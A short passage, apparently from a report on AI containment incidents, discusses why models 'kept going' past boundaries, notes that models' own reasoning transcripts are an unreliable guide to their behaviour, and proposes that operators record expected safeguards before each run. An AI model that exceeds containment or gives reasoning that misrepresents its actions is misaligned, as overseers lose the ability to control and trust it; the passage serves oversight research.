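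The models' motives are uncertain for a different reason. The Record points out that Anthropic reconstructed its incidents from transcripts that include the models' own reasoning, which Anthropic's research has found to be an unreliable guide to what a model is doing. This makes it harder to determine why a model kept going, but it matters much less for containment, since investigators can establish that a connection was open without relying on the model's reasoning.

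Better evidence of what operators believe would have to be recorded before an accident. Before each run, a team could write down what it expects to stop the agent and when someone last tested that safeguard. The verification that Anthropic now asks for before each evaluation could produce such a record with little extra work, if testers also kept the results of failed checks. Those results would show how often operators are wrong about a boundary that no agent has yet crossed.
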